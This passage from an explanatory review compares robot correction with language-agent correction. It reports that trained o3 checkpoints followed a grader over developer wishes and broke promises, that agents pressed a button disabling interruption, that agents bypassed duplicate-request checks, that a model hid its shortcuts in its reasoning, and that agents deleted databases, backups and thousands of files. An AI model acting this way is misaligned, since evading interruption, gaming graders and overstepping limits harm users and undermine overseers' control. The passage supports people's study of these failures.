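A model might also behave well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model taken from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. An automated grader scored the run, which included no safety training.

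When the grader, the users and the developers all want the same thing, nobody can tell from a model's behaviour whose wishes it is following. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that these wishes conflicted. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

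Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the later versions also sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. This suggests that the models had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to whatever the documents described, although the trend varied between tests.

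Højmark and colleagues first checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short programming tasks it identified that party every time. But the o3 results come from intermediate versions without safety training, mostly doing programming tasks, so they do not show how a released model would behave.

These results bear on a central assumption of the off-switch game, that the robot's goal is to do what is good for the person and that it treats the person's decision as evidence about what that is. The later versions of o3 often followed the grader even when they had learned that their developers wanted something else. The goal of a model like that is the grader's approval, and a correction may teach it only what the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may stop behaving well when it expects no grader or when the grader is easy to mislead.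 They did not test whether it would resist being stopped.

### Language models with an off switch

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested language models on a simple version of the choice to prevent an interruption. The agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. In each attempt, one square on the direct route had a 50% chance of freezing the agent, which made the attempt fail. A longer route passed over a button that disabled the freezing. If nothing stopped the agent, the direct route earned 42 points and the longer one 38.

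Without any safety feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the longer route and pressed the button. Gallego had not told the model that anyone wanted the interruption to work, so pressing it was a reasonable way to earn points and is weak evidence of how the model would treat a person's stop button. Gemini 3 Flash rarely pressed the button, with or without feedback.

Gallego then warned the model after each unsafe action, telling it only that the action was dangerous. After every three attempts, the model reviewed the warnings and wrote rules for the next three. With this feedback, Sonnet learned to take the direct route and accept the risk of being frozen. It did so even when half of the harmless steps also triggered warnings.

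The rules Sonnet wrote included "avoid cell B: it is a dangerous hazard. Cell I is safe". Cell B was the button, and cell I was the square that could freeze the agent. Sonnet had learned to leave the button alone, but nothing in this rule is about people who might need to interrupt the agent, so the rule might not help with an off switch that looked different.

In both this experiment and the off-switch game, an agent chooses whether to allow interruption. But the freezing in Gallego's experiment was random and carried no information about whether the agent was doing well, so the agent was not deciding whether to trust a person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot gains nothing from deferring to a switch that is pressed at random. Gallego also left the model's parameters unchanged, so the experiment does not test whether training on people's interruptions makes a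 model resist them.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that, in a similar grid world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking received a near-perfect score for allowing itself to be interrupted, but did so by accident. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. It walked straight onto the square, and when the system shut it down, it concluded that it had picked the object up.

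## Which lessons depend on having a body?

A robot arm has weight, takes time to move and can't put spilled coffee back into a mug. Methods for correcting robots rely on physical facts like these, some of which have close counterparts in software while others have none.

### Stopping safely

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Stopping safely can be difficult because a stopped machine may still be holding something. The regulation also requires machines to be designed so that a load can't fall if the power fails or the operator stops operating them.

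Manufacturers therefore give robots ways to hold still. According to Omron's safety manual for one robot arm, an emergency stop locks the brakes on every joint so that the arm doesn't sag under its own weight. ISO's 2025 standard for industrial robots also covers ordinary stops, such as those at the end of a shift. The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that these stops should not release the load unintentionally.

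Some robots need power to hold still. Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe, but Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that it can make a humanoid robot fall. Current humanoids weigh 66 kg on average, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025). Most safety standards forbid a stop that introduces new hazards. But a moving humanoid may have to keep moving briefly to regain its balance, and those movements can be hazardous too.

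A language agent can halt between tool calls without falling over, but it may leave the system it was working on in a worse state. Suppose an agent is migrating a database to a new structure. It copies 100,000 customers' addresses to a new table in batches and deletes each batch from the old table. The programmer interrupts it after 60,000. The company's website still reads the old table, so 60,000 customers now appear to have no address. Someone has to finish or reverse the migration to make the system safe, just as the humanoid needs further action after a stop.

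Databases have something similar to the arm's brakes. A programmer can group changes into a transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. If the agent had moved all the addresses in one transaction, an interruption would have left the old table intact. Messages have no such protection. If an agent is telling 40 people that a meeting has moved from Tuesday to Wednesday and someone stops it after 15, 15 people will come on Wednesday and 25 on Tuesday.

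Two other rules in the regulation would make sense for agents. A machine's stop controls must be able to stop connected equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. An interrupt key that stops only the agent could leave its last command running on the database server. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. A programmer who interrupts a migration to ask a question would not want the agent to answer and then go on deleting addresses.

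The requirements for robots are established safety practice. The argument for applying them to agents is based on how databases and email work, not on experiments with interrupted agents.

### Undoing a mistake and trying again

When a real robot fails, someone usually has to put the objects back before it can try again. The robot-hand system described earlier can return the hand to its pose from a few seconds before, but that doesn't put a dropped object back between its fingers. Software can often save its state and return to it exactly. Simulated robots can be reset the same way, so the ability to reset exactly depends on the environment, not on whether the learner is a robot or a language model.

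In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps coding agents. Every time the model makes a decision, their system saves a checkpoint of the conversation and the files in the agent's working directory. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it learned from the failed attempt. The system then restores that checkpoint and adds the note to the conversation.

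They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checked. After each unsuccessful submission, the agent received feedback on the first requirement it failed. The table shows how many tasks OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed with the full system and with parts of it removed.

| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on from where it was | 62.2% |
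| Restore files and conversation, with a note | 87.8% |
| Restore the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Restore both, but without a note | 51.2% |
| Restore the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring only the conversation was worse than not going back at all, because the agent's history then described files that had since changed. Going back without a note was also worse, because the agent could repeat its mistake.

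In one task, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and preserve six deliberately damaged test files. It ran a program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the damaged files with valid images. The three strategies that Zhuang and colleagues compared on this task had different results:

- **Carrying on.** The agent created new damaged files. The library rejected them, as it should, but their contents did not match the originals. The agent finished one requirement short.
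- **Starting again.** This brought back the original files but threw away the completed repairs. The agent started again 26 times and never met every requirement.
- **Rewinding.** The agent went back to just before the mistake, kept its repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

Zhuang and colleagues built these tasks themselves, and many involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the gain was much smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

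Saved states also let researchers try different remedies for the same mistake. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 attempts that had failed the same requirement five times in a row and made two copies of each. The agent could rewind in one copy but could only continue in the other. It recovered in 15 of the 50 cases with rewinding and 4 without.

A programmer could compare corrections in the same way. They could copy the agent at the point where it deleted nightly.conf, tell one copy "keep nightly.conf" and another "keep the files that the deployment system reads", and see which copy also kept weekly.conf. This is still only a proposal, and one run of each copy might not be enough. When Zhuang and colleagues repeated the same combination of task, model and strategy three times, all three runs had the same outcome in only 75% of cases.

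### What a checkpoint can't restore

AgentRewind restores only the files in the working directory, so it can't undo network requests or changes to outside services. Some systems restore even less. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting turns from an agent's conversation doesn't undo the agent's file changes or the requests it has sent. A complete rollback must also remove the abandoned turns from the saved session history and reverse anything the agent wrote to its long-term memory. Otherwise, a later session could load the mistake again.

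In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, 2026). The company was PocketOS, and the agent also deleted the backups (Smith, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, 2026). A checkpoint of the project's files would not have restored a live database stored elsewhere. Backups could have restored it, but only if the agent had been unable to delete them.

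Restoring a checkpoint can also make an agent repeat an action. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. Its conversation no longer mentions the payment, so it pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated such a double payment.

Many services check for repeated requests, but these checks usually assume that a program will send the same request each time. In the *ACRFence* (2026) experiments, language agents bypassed the checks by producing different tool calls after a restore. The paper proposes recording irreversible actions in a separate log and having another language model compare each new action with that log. The researchers had not yet tested this remedy.

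*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working and remembering over long periods, identifies rollback as the rarest capability it covers. Systems that can reverse a payment or a deletion are rarer still. Anthropic's data suggested that only a small share of agents' actions are irreversible, but for those actions a checkpoint is no substitute for a person's approval.

A system can sometimes delay the irreversible step instead. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which a buffer held agents' external actions until the system had checked them. This delay reduced irreversible mistakes. If the 40 messages about the meeting had waited in an outbox, stopping the agent after 15 would have been harmless.

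### Speed

A person teaching an industrial robot may have to stand within its reach. The robot must then move no faster than 250 millimetres a second, which OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes as slow enough for a person to avoid dangerous contact. The person must also hold a switch in its middle position, and the robot stops if they release it or squeeze it too hard. The operators who supervised Sirius took about two seconds to react, and an arm moving at the speed limit would travel half a metre in that time.

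Software has no natural speed limit of this kind. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files. That is about 466 files a second, so it would have deleted more than 900 in the time a Sirius operator needed to react. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletions to mishandled junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A command that seems to affect one folder can therefore reach others.

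This reported incident shows why robotics methods that expect a person to react during a movement, such as HG-DAgger, don't transfer directly to language agents. A harmful command may finish running before a programmer has read it. Because this is only one incident, it doesn't show how fast agents usually do damage.

An agent can also be easier to slow down than a robot, because it can usually wait between tool calls. It could work at full speed on files that can be restored from a checkpoint and pause only before sending a message or changing a live database.

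Pausing to check every action is less promising. Zhuang and colleagues tested a safety model that reviewed each tool call before it ran and rejected those it judged unsafe. With GPT-5.4, the review made the agent markedly less successful than it was without review. With a smaller model, the review made little difference.

### Errors that look like good work

Someone who knows nothing about a robot's task may still notice that its arm is shaking or heading towards a laptop. A language agent's mistakes can be much less obvious. In the astronomy task, the replacement files looked right to anyone who only checked that the library rejected them. To find the mistake, someone had to compare the files with the originals.

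An agent can also run a correct command in the wrong place. According to a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's database after confusing the live system with a test one. Backups recovered only some of the data. In a test system, deleting everything and starting again is often sensible, so the command itself might not have looked alarming.

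These cases show that an agent's errors can be hard to see, but they don't show that such errors are generally harder to see than a robot's. A robot can also fail without looking wrong, as when it places a part one millimetre out of position. Comparing the two would require an experiment in which people looked for similarly serious errors in both.

One clear advantage of agents is that their software can record every tool call and result as text. A programmer can search this log for every deletion, whereas someone reviewing a robot's work may have to watch a video and still not see how hard its gripper was squeezing. AgentRewind also records what each action changed in the working directory.

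In the tests by Zhuang and colleagues, the average attempt contained about 50 to 337 recorded events, depending on the model. At ten seconds per event, reading the complete log of an average attempt would take 8 to 56 minutes.

The log may also lack the most important information. For example, it can show that a program ran with a certain setting without showing that this setting overwrites files. The agent's written reasoning might explain what it was trying to do but can also leave things out. In the small Gemini training run that Google described, a model mentioned its shortcuts less often after a penalty was accidentally applied to its reasoning. Reviewers also need the original log, not just the history that the model reads, because agent software often shortens that history to save space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that this shortening can remove limits the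 user has set.

### How hard a person pushes

A push shows both the direction and the size of the change a person wants. In Losey and colleagues' method, a push that lowers the mug twice as far changes the weight on height twice as much. BlenDAgger instead gives the robot less control the harder the person pushes. Both teams tested their methods with people on real robots.

The size of an edit is a less reliable measure of how much change a person wants than the force of a push, as Gröner and Chiou's study of edited summaries showed, and pressing a key harder adds no information. But a programmer can say how much in words, and "Cut this report by a third" is more precise than a push if the agent follows it.

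Small physical corrections also tend to have small effects. If someone nudges a robot's arm two centimetres to the left, it usually ends up about two centimetres to the left. In software, though, one word can reverse the result. In the astronomy task, one setting made the program overwrite the damaged files, and another made it copy them and leave the originals alone.

Training can have the same effect. Suppose a model assigns a 51% probability to deleting a file and 49% to keeping it, and the software always picks the more likely action. A correction that moves two percentage points from deleting to keeping reverses what the agent does. If the probabilities had been 90% and 10%, the same correction would not have changed the agent's behavior, and a developer who tested it on that file might conclude that the training had failed.

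Small changes can have large effects in robots too. When an arm is heading straight for the middle of a laptop, a slight push can determine whether it goes around the left side or the right. A gripper that opens slightly too far drops the mug. For language agents, the claim that small corrections can have large effects is based on examples and on how the software chooses actions. The studies of user edits did not measure how often this happens.

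### One correction, many copies

A correction to a robot often applies only to that machine in that place. OSHA advises employers to assess the risks of each robot application separately, even when the equipment is identical. Two identical robots may handle different parts, and one may stand next to a wall while the other stands next to a walkway. A correction that keeps the first robot away from the wall could be useless to the second, or move it towards people on the walkway.

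Many people use the same language model, so training it on a correction can change its behaviour for all of them. Training on users' responses taught Cursor's Composer agent to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and this bad lesson spread to its other users.

Suppose a developer trains a model on logs of programmers restoring configuration files, and the model learns never to delete one. If 100,000 people use the model and the rule is wrong for 1% of them, the training causes a problem for 1,000 people who never made the correction. They may not report it, because leaving unnecessary files behind causes less trouble than deleting useful ones.

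Cursor measured average differences between versions of its model, not how one person's correction affected everyone else, so the size of that effect is uncertain. A single example may have little influence among thousands of others, but a mistake that many users make could have a lot.

The difference also depends more on where the developer stores the correction than on having a body. Robots that share a VLA can share a bad lesson too. A programmer can keep a correction to a coding agent local by saving it in the project's standing instructions. "The deployment system reads nightly.conf" belongs there because it is true of only one company. "Check which programs read a file before deleting it" would be useful to nearly everyone, so there is a better case for training it into the shared model.
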